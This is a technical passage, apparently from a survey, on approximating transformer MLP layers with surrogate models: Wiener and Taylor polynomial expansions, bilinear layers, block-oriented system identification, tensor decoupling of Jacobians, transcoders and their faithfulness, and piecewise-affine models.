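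The Taylor series for GELU about zero converges everywhere, but a truncated version can still be useless over the range of inputs a neuron receives. At $z=3$, GELU is almost exactly 3, while the degree-two polynomial gives 5.1 and the degree-four polynomial gives −0.3.

The Wiener expansion fits the polynomial to a distribution of inputs. It replaces the powers of $z$ with polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under that distribution. For a standard normal $z$ these are the Hermite polynomials, which begin

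$$\mathrm{He}_1=z,\qquad \mathrm{He}_2=z^2-1,\qquad \mathrm{He}_3=z^3-3z .$$

Applying Stein's lemma $k$ times gives the coefficient of $\mathrm{He}_k$ as $\mathbb{E}[\phi^{(k)}(z)]/k!$. This is the Taylor coefficient with the derivative at a point replaced by the average derivative over the inputs. The degree-one coefficient is the average slope, so the Wiener expansion begins with the best linear approximation. For a ReLU, the average derivatives exist even though the derivatives at the bend do not.

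The table compares the two expansions for a GELU neuron with a standard normal pre-activation. The entries are shares of variance explained, derived from Gaussian integrals.

| Highest degree | Taylor expansion about zero | Wiener expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.997 |
| 6 | −0.17 | 0.999 |

The Taylor polynomial becomes less accurate after degree two, and at degree six it is less accurate than predicting the mean. Each new term improves the fit near zero but adds a larger error in the tails.

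Because the Wiener terms are uncorrelated, their variances sum, and each coefficient stays the same when higher terms are added. Truncating the expansion at any degree therefore gives the best polynomial of that degree. Wray and Green point out that every finite Wiener series can also be written as a Volterra series, so the two approximate equally well in principle. The Wiener form is easier to estimate, but its coefficients depend on the input distribution as well as the system.

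Two methods for neural networks use the Taylor form. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) expands each activation function about zero and combines the results layer by layer into one polynomial for the whole network. The degrees multiply, so two layers expanded to degree three give a polynomial of degree nine. Morala and colleagues constrain the network during training to keep the method workable, and they apply it to tabular data with far fewer than 768 inputs. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) expands the MLPs of large language models about a local point and publishes the expansion's coefficients in place of the weights, so that others can run a model without learning its weights.

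### A ReLU neuron, degree by degree

The best quadratic for a ReLU with a standard normal pre-activation is approximately

$$\max(0,z)\approx0.20+0.50z+0.20z^2 .$$

The approximation stays within 0.2 of the true function between −2 and 2, but at $z=-4$ it gives 1.4 where the neuron outputs zero. The next table splits the neuron's variance by degree for this case and for the rarely active neuron whose pre-activation has mean −2. The values again come from Gaussian integrals.

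| Degree | Mean 0 | Mean −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 9% |
| 2 | 23% | 26% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% |
| 4 | 2% | 19% |
| 5 and above | 1% | 12% |

A quadratic explains almost all the variance in the first case, but 65 percent of the rarely active neuron's variance lies above degree two. A low-degree polynomial cannot stay flat over 98 percent of the inputs and then rise sharply. If a trained MLP relies on neurons that fire rarely, its nonlinear remainder will probably require high-degree terms.

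How the neurons combine matters as much as their individual shapes. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between the pre-activations of neurons $i$ and $j$, and $a_{ik}$ the coefficient of $\mathrm{He}_k$ for neuron $i$, after rescaling its pre-activation to mean zero and variance one. For Gaussian inputs, the part of the MLP's output variance that belongs to degree $k$ is

$$k!\sum_{i,j}a_{ik}\,a_{jk}\,\rho_{ij}^{\,k}\;(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

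The sum uses the fact that two Hermite polynomials of degree $k$ have covariance $k!\,\rho^k$. From the MLP's weights and the input covariance, the sum gives the MLP's full profile by degree. For GPT-2 small, the largest array in the computation is 3,072 by 3,072.

Nonlinear neurons can form a nearly linear MLP because of the power $\rho^k$. Suppose that 500 ReLU neurons have standard normal pre-activations with pairwise correlations of 0.1, and all write to the same output with equal weight. The linear parts of any two neurons then have a correlation of 0.1, but their quadratic parts have a correlation of only 0.01. As a result, the sum is 96 percent linear, although each neuron is only 73 percent linear. By contrast, two neurons with opposite input weights and equal output weights compute $|z|$, which has no linear part and is 88 percent quadratic. So even if every neuron in a model had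 the same distribution of pre-activations, its MLPs could differ in linearity as widely as the ones Whipp measured.

### Least-squares polynomials in closed form

Belrose and Rigg, whose formula for the best linear approximation appeared earlier, also derive the best polynomial of any degree for MLPs and gated layers with Gaussian inputs. They treat each product of inputs as an extra input and solve the ordinary least-squares problem. For a quadratic, this requires averages such as $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\,x_jx_k]$, which look like integrals over many variables. Belrose and Rigg reduce them to integrals over one. They write each input as $x_j=\alpha_j+\beta_jz+\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is independent of the pre-activation $z$. Multiplying out gives

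$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)x_jx_k]=\beta_j\beta_k\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)z^2]+(\alpha_j\beta_k+\alpha_k\beta_j)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)z]+\big(\alpha_j\alpha_k+\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_j,\varepsilon_k)\big)\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)].$$

The remaining integrals have closed forms for ReLU and GELU, and numerical integration handles other activation functions.

They tested the quadratic on the digit classifier described earlier, which they trained on the MNIST image collection. At the end of training, the quadratic explained over 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs.

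The quadratic fit was only partly closed-form. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 products of two pixels, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. For standard normal inputs that matrix is diagonal, so Belrose and Rigg solved that case exactly and then refined the coefficients by gradient descent on samples from the Gaussian mixture that models the images. They expect the result to be close to the optimum because the problem is convex. A convex problem has no false minima, but gradient descent can still converge slowly, as it did in Whipp's 50,000-step linear fit. If the refinement stopped early, the best quadratic would score higher than the one they report.

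Belrose and Rigg also fitted polynomials to checkpoints saved during training. Both the linear and quadratic fits improved over the first few hundred steps. The linear fit's unexplained variance began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit's barely changed. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns mainly quadratic features. The early improvement is less certain, because it disappeared when they measured the difference between output probabilities instead of unexplained variance.

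The polynomials also predicted how the network would respond to altered images. In the earlier experiment, removing the linear approximation's leading directions from the images reduced the network's accuracy, and the accuracy of both polynomials closely tracked that drop. This is good evidence that the approximations hold somewhat outside the distribution used to fit them. But the directions came from the linear coefficients, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the quadratic coefficients are right.

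The paper acknowledges that real inputs may not resemble a Gaussian mixture, and recommends using the closed-form solution as a starting point for further fitting when they don't. It considers degree two the highest practical degree because the method stores the kernel as a full array. It also notes that the method offers little help in interpreting a network if the best quadratic fits poorly. The paper leaves transformers to future work, and results from a network that sorts small images into ten classes are weak evidence about an MLP with 768 outputs inside a language model.

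### Quadratic surrogates for transformer MLPs

Whipp also tested a restricted quadratic on the 36 MLPs from the survey of linear fits. It kept the exact best affine map fixed and added a trainable quadratic part of rank 16, in effect using 16 products instead of 295,296. The median gain in variance explained was below 0.01, and the largest gains were 0.126 at Pythia's layer 2 and 0.078 at llama's layer 1. The size of the nonlinear remainder did not predict the gain (correlation 0.004). At llama's layer 4, for example, the remainder holds 61 percent of the variance, and the quadratic part recovered 0.4 percentage points.

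Whipp concludes that a few products cannot recover the remainder, and suggests that its structure is either of higher degree or distributed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The quadratic part of an MLP is a sum over 3,072 neurons. If the neurons contributed equally and their pre-activations were nearly uncorrelated, 16 well-chosen products would capture about 0.5 percent of it, so even an entirely quadratic remainder could produce gains as small as the ones Whipp found. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) provides stronger evidence for high degrees. It reports that polynomials of degree two to seven in the leading input directions also fitted GPT-2's nonlinear remainder poorly.

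Polynomial layers can work well when a model trains with them from the start, even if they fit existing MLPs poorly. In *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built an image generator in which low-rank quadratic layers replace both transformer sublayers. It produced better images than a comparable transformer at every size they tested, by a standard measure of image quality. When they compared individual parts, the quadratic layer that acts within each image patch outperformed the MLP it replaced. Each layer is quadratic, but a stack of $L$ layers has degree $2^L$.

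### Bilinear layers

In one type of MLP, the expansion to degree two is exact. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the activation function:

$$\mathrm{Bilinear}(x)=P\big(Wx\odot Vx\big).$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, analyze such layers directly from their weights. Choose a direction $q$ in the output space. The layer's output along $q$ is a weighted sum of products $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$, where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are rows of $W$ and $V$, so it equals $x^{\top}Qx$ for the symmetric matrix

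$$Q=\tfrac12\sum_a(P^{\top}q)_a\,(w_av_a^{\top}+v_aw_a^{\top}).$$

This matrix is the degree-two Volterra kernel for that output. Its eigenvectors $e_r$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ turn the quadratic into a sum of squares:

$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_r\lambda_r\,(e_r\cdot x)^2 .$$

No cross terms remain, so each eigenvector contributes separately. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few directions explain most of the output. Because of the square, inputs aligned with $e_r$ and $-e_r$ have the same effect. Biases add linear and constant terms, and appending a constant 1 to the input lets the same matrix include them.

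In image classifiers trained on MNIST, the leading eigenvector for a digit typically showed a characteristic stroke. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and the leading eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent.

For language models, Pearce and colleagues took output directions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a model's activations as sums of a few features. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they examined a feature that is active on negation words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its strongest interactions resembled a logical AND, because the feature needed both a negation and an input feature that favors negative words. Two eigenvectors had much larger eigenvalues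 than the rest, and their combined output had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand. In their broader survey of three bilinear language models, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only tokens on which the feature was active. This restriction raises the reported correlations, which were generally lower on the other tokens.

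The approach has two weaknesses in deep models. The useful output directions come from autoencoders trained on data, so the analysis depends on data as well as weights. The eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to one another, even though the model's own features need not be.

Small models seem to perform nearly as well without the activation function. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear language models reached the same loss as SwiGLU models when trained for the same time, and a marginally higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, trained four-layer models on children's stories and reported final losses of 1.907 for bilinear layers and 1.904 for SwiGLU. On MNIST the gap in test loss was larger, at 0.143 against 0.073, although accuracy was nearly equal.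 Neither comparison included models as large as those now in common use.

### What SwiGLU adds to a bilinear layer

Many current models have gated layers without biases, and for these an exact identity connects SwiGLU to the bilinear layer. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use it to recover a layer's hidden weights from its responses to chosen inputs. Swish splits into an odd and an even part,

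$$\mathrm{Swish}(u)=\tfrac12u+\tfrac12u\tanh\!\big(\tfrac u2\big),$$

so a hidden unit with gate pre-activation $u$ and second factor $v$ computes

$$\mathrm{Swish}(u)\,v=\tfrac12uv+\tfrac12u\tanh\!\big(\tfrac u2\big)v .$$

The first term is half the output of a bilinear layer with the same weights. Flipping the sign of the input leaves this term unchanged but flips the sign of the second, so Shi and Fu separate the two by comparing the responses at $x$ and $-x$. Someone who has the weights can compute both terms at any recorded input, without feeding in artificial vectors, and can apply the eigenvector analysis exactly to the first term.

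The size of the second term depends on the inputs. If $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables, Gaussian integrals give the following split for one unit.

| Part of the output | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Linear | 12% |
| Quadratic (half the bilinear layer) | 70% |
| Cubic | 17% |
| Higher degrees | 0.4% |

The linear and cubic parts both come from the term with the hyperbolic tangent. Near zero, that term is approximately $u^2v/4$, so a Taylor expansion about zero has no linear part. The Wiener expansion has one because $u^2$ has a positive average, so the term tends to rise and fall with $v$.

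These shares don't describe trained models well. The best affine map explains between 37 and 98 percent of the variance in llama-160m's MLPs, far more than 12 percent. Pre-activations with large means could account for much of the difference. If $u$ and $v$ are independent, each with mean 3 and variance 1, their product has variance 19, of which 18 comes from the linear terms $3u$ and $3v$. An affine map would then explain about 95 percent of the variance of even an exactly bilinear unit.

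## Block-oriented models: chains of linear maps and simple nonlinearities

A general polynomial surrogate gives every product of inputs its own coefficient. Block-oriented models need far fewer parameters because they assume that the system consists of linear blocks, which may have memory, connected to simple, memoryless nonlinear functions of one variable.

### The models

In the formulas below, $G$ and $S$ are linear filters, $f$ and $g$ are one-variable functions, and $G[u]$ is the output of $G$ for the input signal $u$. Most of the examples come from the survey by Schoukens and Tiels.

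| Model | Formula | Engineering example |
|---|---|---|
| Hammerstein | $y=S[f(u)]$ | a nonlinear actuator driving a linear process |
| Wiener | $y=g(G[u])$ | a linear process with a nonlinear sensor |
| Wiener-Hammerstein | $y=S[f(G[u])]$ | the benchmark circuit described earlier |
| Hammerstein-Wiener | $y=g(G[f(u)])$ | a radio-frequency power amplifier |
| Parallel Wiener-Hammerstein | $y=\sum_k S_k[f_k(G_k[u])]$ | a device with several signal paths |

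With Gaussian inputs, the best linear approximation of each of the first three models is the product of its linear blocks times a constant. For a Wiener or Hammerstein system, a linear fit therefore recovers the filter, and a second regression recovers the curve. A Wiener-Hammerstein system is harder to identify because the linear fit gives only the product of $G$ and $S$. One method in the survey tries every way of dividing the poles and zeros (the constants that define the filters) between the two blocks and keeps the division that fits best. With 20 real poles and zeros, this requires about a million regressions.

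Parallel Wiener-Hammerstein models are universal approximators, so with enough branches they can fit any system in a very broad class. A close fit with many branches is therefore weak evidence that the system itself has those branches.

### An MLP has one branch per neuron

An MLP has no memory, so each filter reduces to a vector of weights. Let $w_i$ be the input weights of neuron $i$, $b_i$ its bias and $v_i$ its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Then

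$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=b_{\text{out}}+\sum_i v_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

A standard MLP sums the outputs of parallel branches, one per hidden neuron. Each branch maps the input linearly to one number, applies a one-variable curve, and maps the result linearly to the output space. The MLP is therefore exactly a memoryless parallel Wiener-Hammerstein system. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 branches, all with the same GELU curve shifted by different biases. Because this form is known in advance, identification is useful for testing whether far fewer branches, with freely chosen curves, would reproduce the MLP on real text.

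An arbitrary function would need many more than 3,072 branches. *Identifiability of an X-rank decomposition of polynomial maps* (Comon, Qi and Usevich, 2016) gives a lower bound on the number of branches by counting free parameters. A purely quadratic map with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 227 million coefficients, while a branch with a squared curve has 1,535 free parameters, so a typical quadratic map needs at least 147,745 branches. A surrogate with a few hundred branches could match an MLP only if the trained weights or the inputs had some special structure.

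SwiGLU falls outside the plain family, because each hidden unit's output, $\mathrm{Swish}(u)\,v$, depends on two different linear functions of the input. No finite number of one-variable branches reproduces this product exactly, because that would require Swish to be a polynomial. But three branches can come close. The identities

$$uv=\tfrac14\big[(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2\big],\qquad u^2v=\tfrac16\big[(u+v)^3-(u-v)^3-2v^3\big]$$

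show that cubic curves along $u+v$, $u-v$ and $v$ cover all of the unit's terms up to degree three. If $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables, those terms hold 99.6 percent of the unit's variance, according to the breakdown by degree given earlier. This is a derived result, and trained units with other input distributions may need more branches.

### Recovering branches from Jacobians

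Suppose that an investigator can evaluate a system but does not know its branches. Dreesen, Ishteva and Schoukens (2014), in *Decoupling Multivariate Polynomials Using First-Order Information*, recover them from the system's Jacobians. By the chain rule, a system with curves $g_i$ has the Jacobian

$$J(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{r} g_i'(w_i\cdot x)\;v_iw_i^{\top}.$$

The matrices $v_iw_i^{\top}$ are the same at every input, and only the slopes in front of them change. With a preliminary linear fit and a final joint optimization, as in the methods that Schoukens and Tiels describe, the procedure has five steps:

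1. Fit the best linear approximation, which shows how much of the output the nonlinear part has to explain.
2. Compute the Jacobian at $N$ inputs and stack the matrices into a three-way array, or tensor.
3. Factor the tensor into $r$ terms, each the product of an output direction $v_i$, an input direction $w_i$ and a list of $N$ slopes. This is called a canonical polyadic decomposition.
4. Compute $w_i\cdot x$ for each recorded input and fit the curves $g_i$ to the recorded outputs. For polynomial curves this is an ordinary least-squares problem.
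5. Adjust all the parameters together to reduce the output error, and test the result on new inputs.

The linear approximation can also supply the matrices for the second step, because with Gaussian inputs it is an average Jacobian, as shown earlier. Engineers measure it at several signal strengths or offsets, and the rank of the stacked results indicates the number of branches. The rank doesn't identify the branches themselves, since the components of a matrix factorization can be mixed freely, but the tensor's third dimension usually removes that freedom. The same approach would suit ReLU neurons, whose slopes jump at the bend.

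Another option is to factor the Volterra kernels. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, for polynomial activations, these have one component per hidden neuron. Usevich and colleagues start from kernels because stacking Jacobians fails for a system with one output. Each Jacobian is then a single row, so the stack is a matrix rather than a third-order tensor. *Decoupling multivariate functions using second-order information and tensors* (2018) uses second derivatives instead.

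For an MLP with 768 outputs, Jacobians are much more practical than kernels. The degree-three kernel alone would have about 58 billion coefficients, while the Jacobian tensor has three dimensions regardless of the degree. Evaluated at 3,072 input points, the tensor would hold 1.8 billion numbers, or about 7 gigabytes in single precision. Dreesen and colleagues' worked examples have at most three input variables and four branches, so they provide little evidence about whether the factorization would succeed at this size.

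A surrogate with fewer branches than the MLP also has no exact factorization. *Weighted tensor decomposition for approximate decoupling of multivariate polynomials* (Hollander, Dreesen and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to approximate cases by weighting the errors. Without suitable weights, the factorization minimizes errors in the slopes rather than in the outputs.

### A case with two inputs and two branches

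The following example is adapted from Dreesen and colleagues, with misprinted coefficients corrected. The system has the outputs

$$\begin{aligned}y_1&=54u_1^3-54u_1^2u_2+18u_1u_2^2-2u_2^3+8u_1^2+16u_1u_2+8u_2^2+8u_2+1,\\ y_2&=-27u_1^3+27u_1^2u_2-9u_1u_2^2+u_2^3-24u_1^2-48u_1u_2-24u_2^2-15u_1-19u_2-3.\end{aligned}$$

The Jacobians at the inputs $(-1,0)$ and $(1,-2)$ are

$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}146&-62\\-48&56\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}434&-158\\-192&104\end{pmatrix}.$$

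With two branches, both matrices have the form $J_k = M D_k N$, where the columns of $M$ are the output directions, the rows of $N$ are the input directions, and $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes. The input directions cancel in the product $J_1J_2^{-1}=M D_1D_2^{-1}M^{-1}$, so its eigenvectors are the output directions. These are $(1,-3)$ and $(2,-1)$, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.351.

The input directions follow from

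$$M^{-1}J_1=\begin{pmatrix}-10&-10\\78&-26\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rows are proportional to $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, so the branches read $z_1=u_1+u_2$ and $z_2=3u_1-u_2$. To find the curves, the investigator multiplies recorded outputs by $M^{-1}$, which separates the branches. At the first input the outputs are $(-45,15)$, and the separated values are 3 at $z_1=-1$ and −24 at $z_2=-3$. Four inputs with distinct values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are enough to fix two cubic curves:

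$$g_1(z_1)=8z_1^2+6z_1+1,\qquad g_2(z_2)=z_2^3-z_2 .$$

Each eigenvalue is the ratio of one branch's slopes at the two inputs. If both slopes had changed by the same factor, the eigenvalues would have been equal and any mixture of the two output directions would have fitted. Adding inputs usually resolves this ambiguity, but two linear branches can never be separated because their slopes are constant.

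### What the data cannot determine

Dreesen and colleagues write the first branch of this system differently, with $x_1=-2u_1-2u_2$ and the curve $2x_1^2-3x_1+1$, which gives the same outputs. Doubling or reversing an input direction doesn't change the outputs if the curve changes to compensate, and scale can move between the curve and the output direction in the same way. The order of the branches is also arbitrary. If there are more branches than outputs, constants can also move between curves.

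These ambiguities are mostly harmless, and a fixed activation function removes some of them. With ReLU, only a positive scale factor can be moved between a neuron's input and output weights, and with GELU none can, because a rescaled GELU is a different curve.

Whether the directions themselves are unique is a harder question. Under mild conditions, a theorem by Joseph Kruskal guarantees a unique factorization for $m$ inputs, $n$ outputs and $r$ branches if

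$$\min(m,r)+\min(n,r)\ge r+2 .$$

With 768 inputs and outputs, this condition covers at most 1,534 branches, about half the number in a GPT-2 small MLP. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) prove a similar condition for networks whose activation function is a power $z^d$. For the widths in GPT-2 small, it guarantees uniqueness when $d$ is at least 8. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an MLP that fails them may still have unique branches. They also apply only to exact representations, and a surrogate with fewer branches than the MLP is almost never exact.

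Some functions have many exact representations with entirely different directions. Comon and colleagues illustrate their model with a polynomial that simplifies to $6xy^2+4xy$ and write it as three branches along $x+y$, $x-y$ and $x$. But for any nonzero $c$,

$$6xy^2+4xy=\frac{(x+cy)^3+(x-cy)^3-2x^3}{c^2}+\frac{(x+cy)^2-(x-cy)^2}{c}.$$

Branches along $x+2y$, $x-2y$ and $x$ therefore work equally well, and no amount of data can show which set is "right".

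Gated neurons have the same ambiguity. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note that a gated neuron is approximately bilinear at high activations, and they assign it two input directions, the sum and the difference of its two weight vectors. The bilinear function alone does not determine these directions, because $uv=[(u+cv)^2-(u-cv)^2]/4c$ for any nonzero $c$, so choosing $c=1$ requires another criterion. One possible criterion is to choose the directions in which an input of a given length activates the neuron most strongly, which are the sum and the difference if the weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

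Calling a recovered branch a mechanism requires more evidence than a good fit. Engineers often cannot open the device to check, but an investigator studying an MLP can compare the recovered branches with the actual neurons, as recent work on transcoders has done.

### Transcoders as block-oriented surrogates

Transcoders, the sparse approximations of an MLP mentioned earlier, have the form

$$T(x)=b_2+\sum_j d_j\,\sigma(e_j\cdot x+c_j).$$

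Each hidden unit, called a feature, is a branch. If $\sigma$ is a ReLU, or a JumpReLU (which outputs zero below a threshold and its input above it), the transcoder is a memoryless parallel Wiener-Hammerstein model. The TopK version is slightly outside this family because it keeps only the $k$ largest activations, so whether one branch is active depends on the others.

Transcoders usually have more branches than the MLP has neurons, but they reduce the number of branches needed to explain any one token. For example, the transcoders for Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

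Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. The skip transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* add the linear path $W_{\text{skip}}x$ mentioned earlier. The table gives the percentage increase in the model's loss with each surrogate in place.

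| Model | Active features | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160m | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410m | 32 | 0.49 | not reported | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | not reported | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | not reported | 0.53 |

At a loss of 3 to 4 nats per token, a 0.73 percent increase in loss raises perplexity by 2 to 3 percent. In the same Pythia model, Balogh's affine surrogates raised perplexity by at least 8.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and the layers may too, but it suggests that the nonlinear branches recover much of what an affine map loses. The plain transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32, although more active features should allow a better fit, so differences of a few tenths of a percent may partly reflect how well the training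 went.

The autoencoder has an easier task than the transcoder, because its input is the output it must reproduce. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a model designed so that each MLP output is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed set. The transcoder scored better on every metric in every configuration, although it has to learn both when each vector applies and what that vector contributes.

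The linear path of a skip transcoder creates a new ambiguity. Since $\max(0,z)=z+\max(0,-z)$, a ReLU branch can be replaced by one that detects the opposite direction if the linear path absorbs the difference. Both versions produce the same outputs, so the only basis for choosing between them is the preference for rarely active features.

Other studies report high fidelity in more demanding tests. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), transcoders explained on average 92 percent of the variance of MLP outputs in CLIP and 98 percent in DINOv2, both image models. Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLPs at once lowered its classification accuracy only from 74.3 to 72.9 percent, although its top prediction changed for about one image in ten. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model gave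 the same most probable next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. This is a lenient test, since the rest of the probability distribution can change without affecting the top token.

### Do transcoders recover the MLP's own branches?

A transcoder can fit a network well while using branches that the network does not have. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate using two ReLU neurons per coordinate. On random sparse inputs, the transcoder recovers those neurons. When 5 percent of the data is a single repeated input, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the transcoder also learns a feature, absent from the original network, that detects this input and produces the whole output for it. This reduces activations, because one branch is active for that input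 instead of three.

Olah's proposed remedy resembles tensor decoupling. It penalizes the squared difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, which can be estimated with little compute using random vectors. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorized feature but left some of the other features slightly rotated. Olah presents the work as preliminary and does not expect an exact Jacobian match to be desirable in real models. If one feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain small components from those other things, which the transcoder should not reproduce.

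Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on 13 open-source transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They looked for "neuron features", whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers, these made up a minority of each dictionary but about half or more of all feature activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05.

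The other features were also less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two million-feature transcoders from different random initializations, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. For comparison, the MLP has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About half of the recurring features were neuron features. In transcoders trained with TopK, many of the remaining features stayed close to their random initial directions, so their directions probably reflect the initialization more than the MLP.

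Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a surrogate for the MLP from its own neurons, keeping only the most active ones on each token and applying a trained linear map to their activations. It reproduced the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match those probabilities, while transcoders are usually trained only to reduce reconstruction error. Still, much of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

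A few dozen branches per token can be enough to approximate an MLP's effect on predictions, but different tokens need different branches. Transcoders with 256,000 features contained a close match for 93 percent of the neurons in the same Gemma layer, which suggests that processing ordinary text uses nearly all of the layer's neurons. There is little sign that a small fixed set of branches could replace the MLP.

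Features that match no neuron can still be informative. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the intended phrase in 76 percent of cases, while single neurons almost never did. Such a feature may combine several neurons that the model uses together, or it may be a convenient summary of the training text, and we cannot tell which from how well it fits the MLP's outputs.

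Cross-layer transcoders leave even more room for unfaithful branches, because a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model produced particular answers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a small Boolean model whose circuits are known. The transcoder could match the model's behavior even when it replaced a calculation that takes several steps across layers with a sum of one-step calculations.

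## Surrogates that switch between linear maps

A transcoder uses a different small set of branches for each token. A simpler kind of surrogate has a list of affine maps and applies one of them to each token. If a short list were enough to approximate an MLP, most of the MLP's nonlinearity would lie in the choice of map.

### Piecewise-affine and switched models

A piecewise-affine model divides the input space into regions $\mathcal R_1,\dots,\mathcal R_K$ and applies a separate affine map in each:

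$$\hat y=A_kx+c_k\quad\text{if }x\in\mathcal R_k .$$

In a switched linear model, something other than the input can choose the map, as when a driver changes gear.

Fitting either model is hard because the investigator has to find both the maps and which data points belong to each. If the assignment is known, least squares finds each map, and if the maps are known, each point goes to the one that fits it best. When both are unknown, finding the switched model with the smallest error is NP-hard, according to *On the complexity of switching linear regression* (2015), so no known method solves every case efficiently. The paper also gives an exact algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of data points, but only when the numbers of inputs and maps are fixed, so the algorithm is of little use with 768 inputs.

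A surrogate for an MLP has to choose its map from the input alone. Choosing after seeing the output can badly inflate the score. For example, if the output is standard normal and independent of the input, two constant maps, at 0.8 and −0.8, explain 64 percent of its variance when the investigator picks the closer one for each token, even though the input contains no information about which one is closer.

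### The regions of an MLP

An MLP with ReLU neurons is exactly piecewise affine. Let $D(x)$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active at $x$ and a 0 for each that is not. Then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,D(x)\,(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}} .$$

$D(x)$ changes only when a pre-activation crosses zero, so the MLP is affine wherever the set of active neurons stays the same. The best linear approximation for Gaussian inputs has the same form, with each neuron's average slope replacing the ones and zeros in $D(x)$.

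This description has too many regions to be useful as a summary. Each neuron splits the input space along a flat boundary. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives the maximum number of regions for $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs as $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom nj$, which exceeds $10^{748}$ for 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs. The tokens in a text occupy at most one region each, but two tokens share a region only if they lie on the same side of all 3,072 boundaries, so most tokens probably have a region to themselves. The description then amounts to one Jacobian per token. Even eight affine maps have 4,724,736 parameters, slightly more than the whole MLP in GPT-2 small.

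GELU has no sharp bend, so a GELU MLP is only approximately piecewise affine. GELU differs from ReLU by at most 0.17, and by less than 0.005 when the pre-activation is beyond 3 in either direction. For a standard normal pre-activation, a ReLU plus a constant reproduces 99.3 percent of a GELU neuron's variance, calculated with Gaussian integrals. The match is worse for neurons whose pre-activations stay close to zero. SwiGLU layers are closer to piecewise quadratic, because their active units are nearly bilinear.

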